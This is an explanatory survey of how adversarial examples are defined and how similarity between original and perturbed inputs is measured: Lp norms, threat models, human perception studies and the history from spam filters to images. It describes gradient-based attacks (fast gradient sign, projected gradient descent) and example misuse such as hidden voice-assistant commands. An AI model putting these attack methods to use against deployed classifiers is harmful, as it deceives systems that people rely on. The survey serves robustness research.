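# How similarity is measured between original and adversarial inputs in images, audio, text, graphs and other data

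## What an adversarial example is and where similarity enters the definition

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, while keeping it similar to the original in some stated sense. In the usual example, a program labels a photograph correctly, someone shifts the photograph's colour values by amounts too small to notice, and the program then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The problem is still open. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe neural networks as nowhere near as robust as human vision.

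The program in the illustration is a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set. Its input is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so it is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The classifier computes a score for every category and returns the category with the highest score.

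An attacker can alter a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat by adding a little to some of its 3,072 numbers and subtracting a little from others. Together, these changes are the perturbation. The most common rule for this dataset lets each number change by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A person still sees the cat, but the classifier often doesn't. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network that labels 94.78% of unaltered test photographs correctly, but none when attacked within this limit. Even smaller changes can be enough on larger pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the label that Google's GoogLeNet image classifier gave to a photograph by moving its values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record.

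### The definition and its parts

Write x for the original input, x′ for the perturbed input, F for the classifier and c for the correct class of x. D is a distance function, a rule that gives a number for how far x′ lies from x, and ε (epsilon) is the budget, the largest distance the attacker may use. In the form that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, set out, x′ is an adversarial example when all of this holds:

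F(x) = c, and F(x′) ≠ c, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε

F(x) = c means that the model labels the original correctly. Without this requirement, an attacker would get credit for mistakes the model already makes. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out that if a classifier is right only 80% of the time, an attacker who is free to pick the easiest wrong label needs no change in the other 20% of cases. According to Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, some papers count any x′ that receives a different label from x, whether or not the model labelled x correctly. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes a case in which the model mislabels a photograph but correctly labels a near neighbour of it. The formula alone would allow the untouched photograph to count as an adversarial version of its neighbour. In practice,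 researchers avoid this problem by requiring x to be a real sample from the data.

F(x′) ≠ c means that the model misclassifies the perturbed input. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular label t, so that F(x′) = t. The condition F(x′) ≠ c assumes that x′ still belongs to c, the correct class of the original. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates three versions of the error: the label changed, the label is wrong for x, or the label is wrong for x′. These nearly coincide for small changes but differ for large ones. If someone repaints a cat in an image until it is plainly a dog, "dog" is the right label for x′ but still counts as an error under the formula.

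The definition depends on x′ still showing a cat, and only the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε can ensure this. Suppose x is a photograph of a cat, x′ is an unrelated photograph of a dog, and the model labels both correctly. Without the condition, x′ would count as an adversarial version of x, because F(x) = cat and F(x′) ≠ cat. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would have one adversarial example for every pair of pictures from different classes. Carlini and colleagues use this fact to test attack software. When ε is unlimited, an attack must succeed every time, because it can replace the original with a picture of something else. An attack that fails under these conditions has a bug.

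A finite budget can also be too large. If every value may move by 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. The definition therefore works only when ε is small enough that no allowed change alters the true class. Szegedy and colleagues explicitly assumed that imperceptibly small changes to an image do not normally alter what it shows.

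The distance limit also excludes some real attacks. By 2016 researchers had produced audio that speech-recognition software recognizes as a spoken command but people do not hear as speech. Carlini and Wagner note that, strictly, such recordings are not adversarial examples, because they do not resemble any original input.

D and ε are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Researchers conventionally assume that the attacker knows exactly how the model and its defence work, because a defence that depends on a secret design fails once the design leaks. The threat model must also limit what the attacker may change. Without limits, an attacker could flip bits in the model's stored parameters or sabotage the software that feeds it pictures, and no improvement to the classifier would help against that. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler,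 Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for constraints: they reflect practical limits, such as the attacker's need to go undetected, and they make an evaluation meaningful.

### How the distance limits the attacker's search

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem, and D enters it in one of two places. The attacker can fix the budget and do as much damage as possible inside it:

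maximise L(F(x′), c) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

L is the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is near 0 when the model is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Alternatively the attacker can insist on an error and look for the nearest one:

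minimise D(x, x′) over all x′ with F(x′) ≠ c

In both, the pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, or x′ would not be an image.

Attackers use gradients because 3,072 numbers allow too many possible x′ to try them all. The gradient of the loss has one entry per input value, and each entry measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases slightly. Training already computes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, and the same procedure gives them for the input with little computation. The simplest attack that uses this gradient is Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method, which moves every value by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

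Suppose three of a picture's 3,072 values are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.70, their gradients are +0.20, −0.03 and +0.01, and each value may move by 0.03. To raise the loss, the attacker sets them to 0.53, 0.17 and 0.73. The estimated rise is only 0.03 × (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.01) = 0.0072, but if the remaining values are like these three, the total rise is about 7.4. By the same estimate, a model that gave the correct class a probability of 95% would now give it less than 0.1%. The estimate treats the network as linear, which is only approximately true, but it shows how many tiny changes can combine into a large effect while each stays within the limit.

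A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Whenever a step leaves the region permitted under D, the attacker moves x′ back to the nearest permitted point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that attacks using only gradients will rarely do much better, though an isolated point with higher loss could still exist that no run found.

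In the nearest-error form, the requirement F(x′) ≠ c has no useful gradient because the label changes abruptly. Szegedy and colleagues chose a wrong label to aim for and replaced the requirement with a penalty. They minimised a weighted sum of the size of the perturbation and the loss for the chosen label. Following the gradient of that sum pulls x′ towards both the original and the wrong label. The attacker repeats the search with different weights and keeps the closest success, though the search may have missed a closer one.

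An attack with a fixed budget either succeeds or fails on each image, while a nearest-error search gives a distance for each image, from which the outcome at any budget can be determined. If five images need distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.09, an attacker with a budget of 0.03 succeeds on three and an attacker with a budget of 0.05 succeeds on four.

### What a defence must withstand

Adversarial training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the loss on perturbed inputs rather than on the original training examples. At each step, the developers search for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, then update the parameters using the perturbed input and its original label. Mądry and colleagues write this as choosing the parameters that minimize the average, over training examples, of the highest loss any allowed perturbation can cause. In 2014, Goodfellow and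 colleagues used a one-step version on handwritten digits and cut the error rate against their own fast attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. By 2017, the multi-step version reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks that Mądry's group tried.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof, called a certificate, that no x′ within a given distance of an input x changes the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed randomized smoothing, in which the system classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most frequent answer. A larger majority gives a larger guaranteed distance. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and at least 90% of the copies in agreement, the guaranteed straight-line distance is 0.64. The paper's classifier was provably right on 49% of ImageNet, a large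 collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for perturbations of size up to 0.5. Each certificate takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network and has a small chance of being false. *LipNeXt* (2026) avoids both problems by building networks, now with billions of parameters, whose output provably cannot change faster than a set rate as the input changes.

Both methods protect against the changes that D and ε allow, but may not protect against others. Smoothing also limits the choice of D. Cohen and colleagues proved that smoothing with Gaussian noise gives a guarantee within a certain straight-line distance of the input, and that no larger region can be guaranteed without knowing more about the underlying classifier. In adversarial training, a poorly chosen D can teach the model to disagree with people. Sharif and colleagues observe that if D and ε allow a cat image to be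 changed so much that people would call it a dog, the procedure trains the model to keep answering "cat".

### Making scores comparable

Defended models are usually scored by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly and for which no x′ within the budget changes the answer. Nobody can check every x′, so researchers run a fixed set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might change more answers, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

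Robust accuracy means little without the D and ε used to measure it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, keeps a separate track for each combination, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on four of the tracks. On the track that lets each value in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to 8/255, the best model has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. On the track that instead limits the straight-line distance to 0.5, the *average* model reaches 76.36%. These two figures aren't directly comparable because the limits differ, and Bunzel judges the straight-line limit to be the weaker threat. Compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar design, the models also lose an average of 7.59 percentage points of ordinary accuracy under the per-value limit and 3.50 under the straight-line limit.

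The same rule applies to attackers. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes up to a straight-line distance of 1.5, Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack using another measure may well be informative but does not break the defence.

### A formula in place of a judgment

The definition so far takes D as given. Most work on images takes D from the Lp norms, a family of simple measures of the size of a change. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) states the definition for an arbitrary distance before attributing the choice of Lp norms to practical reasons. One such reason is that an attack has to return to the permitted region after every step, which takes almost no computation when the formula for D is simple.

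What D stands for depends on the kind of data. For a photograph, it is usually a person's judgment of whether the image looks unchanged, or whether it still shows a cat. For malicious software, the altered program must still do its damage, though any number of its bytes may differ from the original. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for three different pixel distances, conceded that "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity" and left the search for a good one to others. D can be small even when a change turns one thing into another. It can also be large when the change is unimportant, as when a photograph of a cat is rotated slightly, which alters nearly every pixel value but still shows the cat.

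## What "similar" can mean

The condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε stands in for whatever the attacker has to preserve, which varies between attacks. Someone streaming a stolen film needs it to stay watchable, while someone walking past a guard in disguise needs to avoid making the guard suspicious. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts these needs into five rules about what an attacker may give to the model. It also defines an adversarial example more broadly than the formula does, as any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it began as a copy of something else.

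### Five rules for the attacker

The rules differ in whether the attacker must start from a given input, and in what the finished input must satisfy.

| Rule | Starting point | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A random sample from the data | A person cannot detect any change from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A random sample from the data | The content stays the same: a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person |
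| Non-suspicious input | Anything | A person would take it for a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Anything | It carries some payload, such as a cat (any cat) or working malicious code |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | None |

The example for content preservation is a pirate who rebroadcasts a pay-per-view boxing match while an automated system looks for copies of it. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen to avoid detection. Viewers notice the changes but don't mind, because they also want the stream to stay up. In other cases the audience is neutral, as when someone alters a compromising picture to get it past a filter and harass the person in it. The altered picture must still clearly show the victim.

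As an example of a non-suspicious input, Gilmer and colleagues imagine a voicemail or television advertisement that sounds innocent but makes a home voice assistant unlock a security system or buy something. They admit that the example assumes someone is in the room listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the order aloud. An attacker who doesn't mind a spoken confirmation probably doesn't mind a strange-sounding recording either, in which case there is no constraint on the input.

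Spam falls under the content constraint. Spammers can send any email that delivers the advertisement and passes the filter, and they can write it from scratch, so there may be no original to compare it with. Malware writers are in the same position, and human perception may be irrelevant to their attacks. In the unconstrained case, a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can try anything that will physically work in front of the camera.

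### Telling apart, labelling and suspecting

Behind the rules are three questions about people, which papers often merge under the word "imperceptible":

- Can a person who compares the two inputs tell them apart?
- Would a person give both the same label?
- Would a person who sees only the perturbed input suspect that someone had altered it?

If people can't tell two inputs apart, they will give them the same label and find neither more suspicious than the other. But people may also label two inputs alike and find them equally suspicious when they can tell them apart, as a few cases show.

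Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right can produce a large pixel distance. The worst case is a pattern of thin stripes with values 0, 1, 0, 1 along a row, because the shift turns the row into 1, 0, 1, 0 and changes every value by the maximum. Someone switching between the two versions on a screen might see the picture jump. Side by side, few people would spot a difference, and nobody would change the label or think the picture had been doctored.

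A sticker on a stop sign is obvious to anyone who compares the sign with a clean one, but drivers still read the sign as a stop sign. Many would not suspect an attack, because stickers and scratches on signs are common and they would take the sticker for ordinary vandalism.

A change to text can alter its meaning without looking suspicious. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) changes one word in the first line of a Shakespeare sonnet to get "Shall I compare thee to a winter's day?" The new line means something different, but it is fluent, and a reader who doesn't know the sonnet has no reason to suspect a change. Another version in the paper, which begins "Am I gonna", keeps the meaning but sounds nothing like Shakespeare. Whether a sentence looks suspicious also depends on the setting, since one that would pass in a small child's homework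 may look odd in an academic paper.

An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. One example is replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the classifier's task is to distinguish modern from early modern English.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) measured labels and suspicion separately for nine attacks that replace words. The 378 participants marked short reviews as positive or negative and said whether a human had written each text or a computer had altered it. They labelled 55.4% of the texts altered by the BAE attack correctly, little better than guessing, and suspected 50.6% of them. For TextFooler, they labelled 85.9% correctly but suspected 61.5%, so the attack that was much better at keeping the label also drew more suspicion. Participants labelled 88.78% of unaltered reviews correctly and suspected 21.43%, so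 an attack can look entirely natural and still draw suspicion about a fifth of the time.

It is possible to define an adversarial example without asking anyone to compare it with its original. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, do this for image attacks that have no pixel limit. Most people must give x and x′ the same label, and the model must get x′ wrong. The third condition concerns R, a person's rating of how modified a single image looks:

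|average R(x′) − average R(x)| ≤ Δ

The average for x is taken over ordinary images from the same source, and Δ is a tolerance, set at 0.2 in the study. What counts as ordinary therefore depends on the data. In a collection full of old, badly lit photographs, an altered image with the same faults is ordinary.

### A test for each question

Researchers can measure when people begin to notice a change to an input by letting them adjust its strength. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), participants used two arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a change to a photograph one step at a time. They submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. The change at that point is the just noticeable difference (JND) for that picture and that direction of change. Some trials were traps in which the picture suddenly became very noisy at step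 20. The analysis used only the 42 of 68 participants who submitted close enough to that step in every trap.

A forced-choice experiment can also measure this threshold. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) describes one in which observers saw an original and a distorted copy and picked the one they thought was distorted. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the threshold is set at the level of distortion where observers are right 75% of the time. Five observers made 1,500 choices in total.

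Side-by-side comparison is a simpler test in which people see a pair of images and say whether they are the same. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) included some identical pairs. Without those, a participant who always answered "different" would appear to detect every change.

To test whether a perturbation changes the label people give an image, Sharif and colleagues showed the original images to one group and the perturbed versions to others, and asked each group what the images showed. The two versions are definitely dissimilar if the groups disagree, and probably similar if they agree. They had considered asking people directly how similar two images were, but images can be alike in too many ways (both might contain the colour blue). Morris and colleagues raise the same problem with text. People may call two sentences similar because only a few words differ, even when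 the meaning has changed, so they should be asked whether the change preserves the meaning.

Agreement on labels is weak evidence that a change is invisible. Sen and colleagues point out that people notice small changes in a normal-sized picture long before they would label it differently. Participants can also pick the right label by luck. With ten labels to choose from, guessing is right one time in ten on average, even when the picture is only noise. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) therefore adds a "Cannot tell" button to separate recognition from guessing.

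To test for suspicion, people should judge each item without seeing the original. This is probably closest to the position of a guard or a content moderator, who usually has no original to compare against. The test is easily spoiled if participants also see the original. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged images one at a time as perturbed or not. But each person saw ten pictures in five versions, one of them unaltered, so participants could compare from memory. Dyrmishi and colleagues avoided this in their test of suspicion by never showing one person both the original and the adversarial version of a text.

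### Why results from different tests do not compare

Suppose participants pick out the perturbed image 60.8% of the time. With two possible answers, that is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If people guess evenly whenever they don't see the change, they saw it in about 22% of trials. With three possible answers, the same score implies that they saw it in about 41% of trials.

*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces to protect people from image generators that can learn a person's appearance from a few pictures. Twenty-six volunteers saw each original next to its perturbed version and chose between "first", "second" and "both images are the same". They scored 60.8% when each pixel value could change by up to 8/255. The paper treats another score, 35%, as chance because there were three answers.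 This is doubtful because every pair contained a perturbed image, so "the same" was always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference and answered honestly would have scored zero, so some of the 35% may be real detection.

People's judgments also depend on whether they see the original. When Dyrmishi and colleagues showed participants only the altered texts, they reported grammar errors in 53.8% of those made by the CLARE attack and 23.7% of those made by BERTAttack. When participants also saw the originals and were asked whether the attack had *added* errors, the order reversed, and they reported added errors in 16.4% of CLARE's texts and 55.4% of BERTAttack's. The two parts of the study also used different texts, and the researchers warn against comparing the figures.

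Some tests also measure whether an altered image looks realistic, which readers may mistake for whether it looks like the original. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) changed the colours or textures of photographs, showed each result beside its original for three seconds, and asked which of the two was realistic. Participants chose the recoloured image 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean that they could not tell which was fake. The images in a pair may still have looked quite different, just as a red car and a blue car are easy to tell apart even though neither looks fake. Fazlija and colleagues had participants rate images one at a time and found that none of six later attacks, including three based on colour, met their standard. This doesn't contradict the 2019 result, since the attacks, the question and the viewing conditions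 all differed.

Gilmer and colleagues note that whether people can distinguish two images also depends on how long they may look and whether they want to find a difference. Someone must also decide how large a change counts as noticeable. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) left this to a majority vote among six US election security experts, who looked at physical examples. The panel accepted changes of up to 16/255 per value as imperceptible, twice the amount that volunteers often spotted in the photographs of faces.

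An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that fool the model within the stated limits. Like robust accuracy, it means little without the threat model, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) also notes. When Morris and colleagues tightened one text attack's limits to agree better with human judgment, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

### Two ways for a distance limit to go wrong

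A distance limit is meant to replace these human judgments with a number. According to Sharif and colleagues, the condition D(x, x′) ≤ ε would ideally be both necessary and sufficient for similarity. It is *necessary* if every x′ that people find similar to x satisfies it, and *sufficient* if every x′ that satisfies it is similar to x.

If the condition isn't necessary, the limit excludes some changes that nobody notices, such as the one-pixel shift. Sen and colleagues call these false rejections. An attacker who stays within the limit misses some usable attacks, which matters little. The defender has a more serious problem, because a model trained only on changes within the limit may appear safe in tests but fail on harmless-looking changes outside it.

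If the condition isn't sufficient, the limit admits changes that everybody notices, called false acceptances. The attacker then wastes effort on inputs that a human inspector would catch, and the defender requires the model to give answers that people would not give. Not every published example made under such a limit is visible, because, as Sharif and colleagues note, an attack may still find an imperceptible change within it.

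Adjusting ε often trades one error for the other. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) alters a photograph of a rose hip, a small red fruit, in four ways. With random noise, motion blur or altered colour saturation, the picture still shows a rose hip. The fourth change turns it into something from another class. The largest change to any value is 240/255 in every version, so D is the same for all four and ε must admit all of them or none. A limit of 240/255 or more admits all four, and a model that resists every allowed change would then have to call the fourth picture a rose hip. Any smaller limit excludes the three harmless versions.

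Whether a limit is sufficient also depends on whether the two inputs must only share a label or must be impossible to tell apart. With noise of 8/255 added to a photo of a face, everyone may still be sure it is the same face while many people can pick out the noisy copy, so the limit would be sufficient only for the first standard. Papers don't always specify which standard they mean. Sen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. A fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

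### Do attackers need to go unnoticed?

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or system whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation, and found no convincing case. Yet nearly every defence paper they surveyed gave the attacker a random starting input and a small Lp budget, and many of these papers cited security as the reason. This set-up is closest to the indistinguishable-perturbation rule in the taxonomy.

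Researchers often motivate work on adversarial examples with a subtly altered stop sign that makes a self-driving car crash. An attacker who wants that result can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which fools the classifier every time and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Another common example is a number plate altered so slightly that police wouldn't notice but a traffic camera would misread it. A misread plate only guarantees that a person will look at the photograph, so the driver would do better with a spray meant to overexpose the plate in any photograph.

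An attacker may not need to change an input at all, because every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and the attacker can submit such inputs until it gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, as adversarial training usually does, makes this easier.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that only have to preserve content. They took the strongest defended model of the time for handwritten digits, from Mądry's group, and changed only the background, leaving every pixel within a distance of two from a bright stroke untouched. The digits stayed readable, but the model's robust accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, typically needed six tries to fool the model. Mądry's group had never promised that the model would withstand changes this large, so the result doesn't break their defence, but it shows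 that the defence gives little protection against an attacker who doesn't care whether the changes are noticed.

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that often nobody is watching. Automated systems check millions of faces so that people don't have to, and an attacker can wait until no one is looking. Borji would drop the distance limit and require only that x′ keep its correct label. This would allow rotation, blur and plainly visible changes, and Borji intends it to make the problem harder.

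Stealth can help an attacker. Sharif and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are dangerous because people don't recognize them. They point out that if airport staff see through a disguise, they can detain the person wearing it. Gilmer and colleagues grant that a less visible attack may run longer undetected and be easier to deny. But these advantages are a matter of degree, and an attacker who can't make the change invisible may well make a visible one. Invisibility matters more for the noise that protects photographs of faces, because people who post pictures of themselves want them to look good, though even they might accept a little visible grain.

 

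The better reason to study small perturbations is scientific. Szegedy's group had no security motive when they reported the effect. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the perturbed picture keeps the original's label, so researchers can generate endless new test images with known labels. A model that misclassifies them has learned something other than what people see. In a note in the 2018 critique, which he co-wrote, Goodfellow says that work on small perturbations is useful basic research when it exposes fundamental shortcomings of neural networks, and that it may later matter for security. The same paper reports that Goodfellow and others had hoped solving this toy problem would help with harder ones, but the best solutions trained directly on the chosen measure and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

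The argument has since moved to language models, where attackers usually face no distance limit at all. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe resistance to small Lp changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a model that resists them may still not be robust. This claim is about models, and doesn't address whether a small distance is necessary or sufficient for similarity. They also present the opposing view that researchers were right to drop artificial limits and study real attackers. They recommend that papers state whether they study real vulnerabilities or try to advance understanding, and that work on understanding use narrow, well-defined problems like the Lp one. Schwinn and colleagues also want measurable sub-problems, and don't think every paper has to address the whole picture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of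 deep learning, keeps the Lp limit as a threat model but calls it "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

For studying what a model has learned, a distance limit only needs to ensure that every x′ inside it keeps its label, even if many other changes that keep the label fall outside. A defender also has to worry about those other changes, because an attacker can use them.

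## Pixel distances and why images became the usual starting point

A digital photograph and its altered copy are two lists of numbers, so the simplest way to compare them is to subtract one list from the other and measure what remains. The Lp norms do this. Write δ (delta) for the perturbation x′ − x, which is a list of n differences, and |δ₁| for the size of the first difference regardless of its sign. Four norms matter here:

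- L0 = the number of differences that are not zero
- L1 = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)
- L∞ (L-infinity) = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1 and L2 come from one general formula, (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), with p set to 1 or 2. As p grows, the formula approaches L∞. Researchers also call L0 a norm, though strictly it isn't one, because doubling a perturbation should double its norm but leaves the L0 count unchanged.

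Each norm limits the attacker differently. With an L0 budget of 30, an attacker can set any 30 values to anything, which allows a small bright patch. Gilmer and colleagues remark that the plainly visible physical alterations to stop signs in one experiment are "small" only in the L0 sense. An L1 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few values or spread across many. L2 is straight-line distance. Because it squares the differences, one large change uses more of the budget than many small ones with the same total. Under L∞, the attacker can change every value in the image, but none by more than the budget.

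### A worked example

The table gives the size of four changes to a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| Fine stripes shift by one pixel | 2,976 | 2,976 | 54.6 | 1 |
| Flat grey replaces the stripes | 3,072 | 1,536 | 27.7 | 0.5 |

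In the top row, L2 is √3,072 × 8/255 = 55.43 × 0.0314 = 1.74. The picture becomes slightly brighter if all the values go up, and faintly grainy if some go up and others go down. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, so L2 is √3 = 1.73, and the picture gains a white dot. The two changes look very different, but almost any L2 budget allows both or neither. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the faint change, and an L0 budget of 3 allows only the dot.

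Sen and colleagues give a formula that explains why the two distances happen to be almost equal at p = 2. If s values each change by the same amount a, the distance is a × s^(1/p), so the number of changed values matters less as p increases. With p = 1, the distance for the faint change is 32 times that for the dot. With p = 3, it is about a third as large (0.46 against 1.44).

With vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide, the shift flips 31 of the 32 columns, because the first column repeats to fill the gap at the left edge. The L2 distance is 54.6, close to the maximum of 55.4 for an image of this size. Replacing the stripes with flat grey gives only about half that distance. Ordinary photographs are smoother, so a shift produces a smaller distance, but Gilmer and colleagues still expect it to be a large change under any Lp norm for most images.

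### The norm decides what an attack looks like

The norm also affects which perturbation an attacker chooses. In the earlier example, the fast gradient sign method moved three values, with gradients of +0.20, −0.03 and +0.01, by 0.03 each. That change measures 0.03 in L∞, 0.052 in L2 and 0.09 in L1. Suppose the attacker must keep the perturbation within one of these sizes and picks the one that raises the estimated loss most.

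| Budget | Best changes to the three values | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ = 0.03 | +0.030, −0.030, +0.030 | 0.0072 |
| L2 = 0.052 | +0.051, −0.008, +0.003 | 0.0105 |
| L1 = 0.09 | +0.090, 0, 0 | 0.0180 |

Under L∞, changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change, so the attacker changes them all. Under L2, the best changes are proportional to the gradients. Under L1, a unit of change counts the same wherever it is made, so the attacker puts all of the change where the gradient is steepest until that value reaches 0 or 1. L∞ attacks therefore tend to leave a faint texture across the whole picture, while L1 attacks leave specks.

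### From spam filters to photographs

Attacks on classifiers are older than the work on images. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that the field began in 2014. They date its first work to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Domingos, one of Dalvi's co-authors, said in a talk that year, *Adversarial Classification* (2004), that a filter could get worse soon after its release because spammers learned to defeat it, and that the only remedy was to keep rebuilding it by hand.

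Lowd and Meek followed in 2005 with *Adversarial Learning*, which already contains a distance function. The spammer has an email xᵃ that they would like to send, and a version x costs them

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where xᵢ is the i-th feature of the email, such as whether it contains a certain word, and aᵢ is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1, this is the L1 distance. But the number stood for what a change cost the spammer, and a word that carries the sales pitch could have a higher price than a filler word. The later work on images kept the arithmetic and gave it another meaning, namely how visible the change is to a person.

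Malware research then began to use gradients. In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used them in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* to get malicious PDF files past detectors. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), attacks on PDF detectors usually only add content to the file. Adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, and later researchers applied the same kind of optimisation to images. The 2013 paper already included an image example, which is reproduced in *AdversariaLib* (2016), a description of a software library. The attack alters a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier reads it as a 7, although the altered digit looks nothing like a 7. The example was included to show the attack visually, which would be hard to do with a list of PDF keywords.

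In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that the best image classifiers of the day also failed in this way under changes that people could hardly see. They measured perturbations with the L2 norm. To compare pictures of different sizes, they reported L2 divided by √n, roughly the typical change per value. The average over 64 ImageNet photographs was 0.0065, less than two steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The network labelled every altered photograph in their illustration as an ostrich.

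The oddity is plainer in their results on handwritten digits, where perturbations with a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. The direction of a change evidently mattered much more than its size, and random changes are almost never in a direction that causes errors.

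A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued for L∞. An ordinary image file records each value to the nearest 1/255, so a classifier shouldn't change its output when every value changes by less than that. But the combined effect of these changes can be large. If a linear model has n weights of average size m, an L∞ change of ε can move its score by ε × m × n. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so with weights of the same average size, the score could move 49 times as far at the same L∞ distance.

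This argument covers only changes smaller than the precision of the file. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, about 64 steps, and defended it differently. Almost every pixel in these images is either ink or blank paper, so a classifier should cope with a change of 0.25 in either direction, and people can still read the digits. They argue that the content survives, rather than that the change is undetectable. The usual budget of 8/255 is also well above the precision of an image file.

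Their fast method mattered as much as the norm. Szegedy's search was too slow to run inside a training loop, but the fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per image, which made adversarial training practical. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues had counted well over fifty papers that limited the attacker to small Lp perturbations. They wrote that most of this research had developed without close ties to the earlier work on spam and malware.

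### What made images convenient

Gradients are useful only if a value can change by a small amount. A pixel value has 256 levels, which is close enough to continuous that an attacker can calculate with fractions and round at the end. But no word is one hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad", and a link in a graph is either present or absent.

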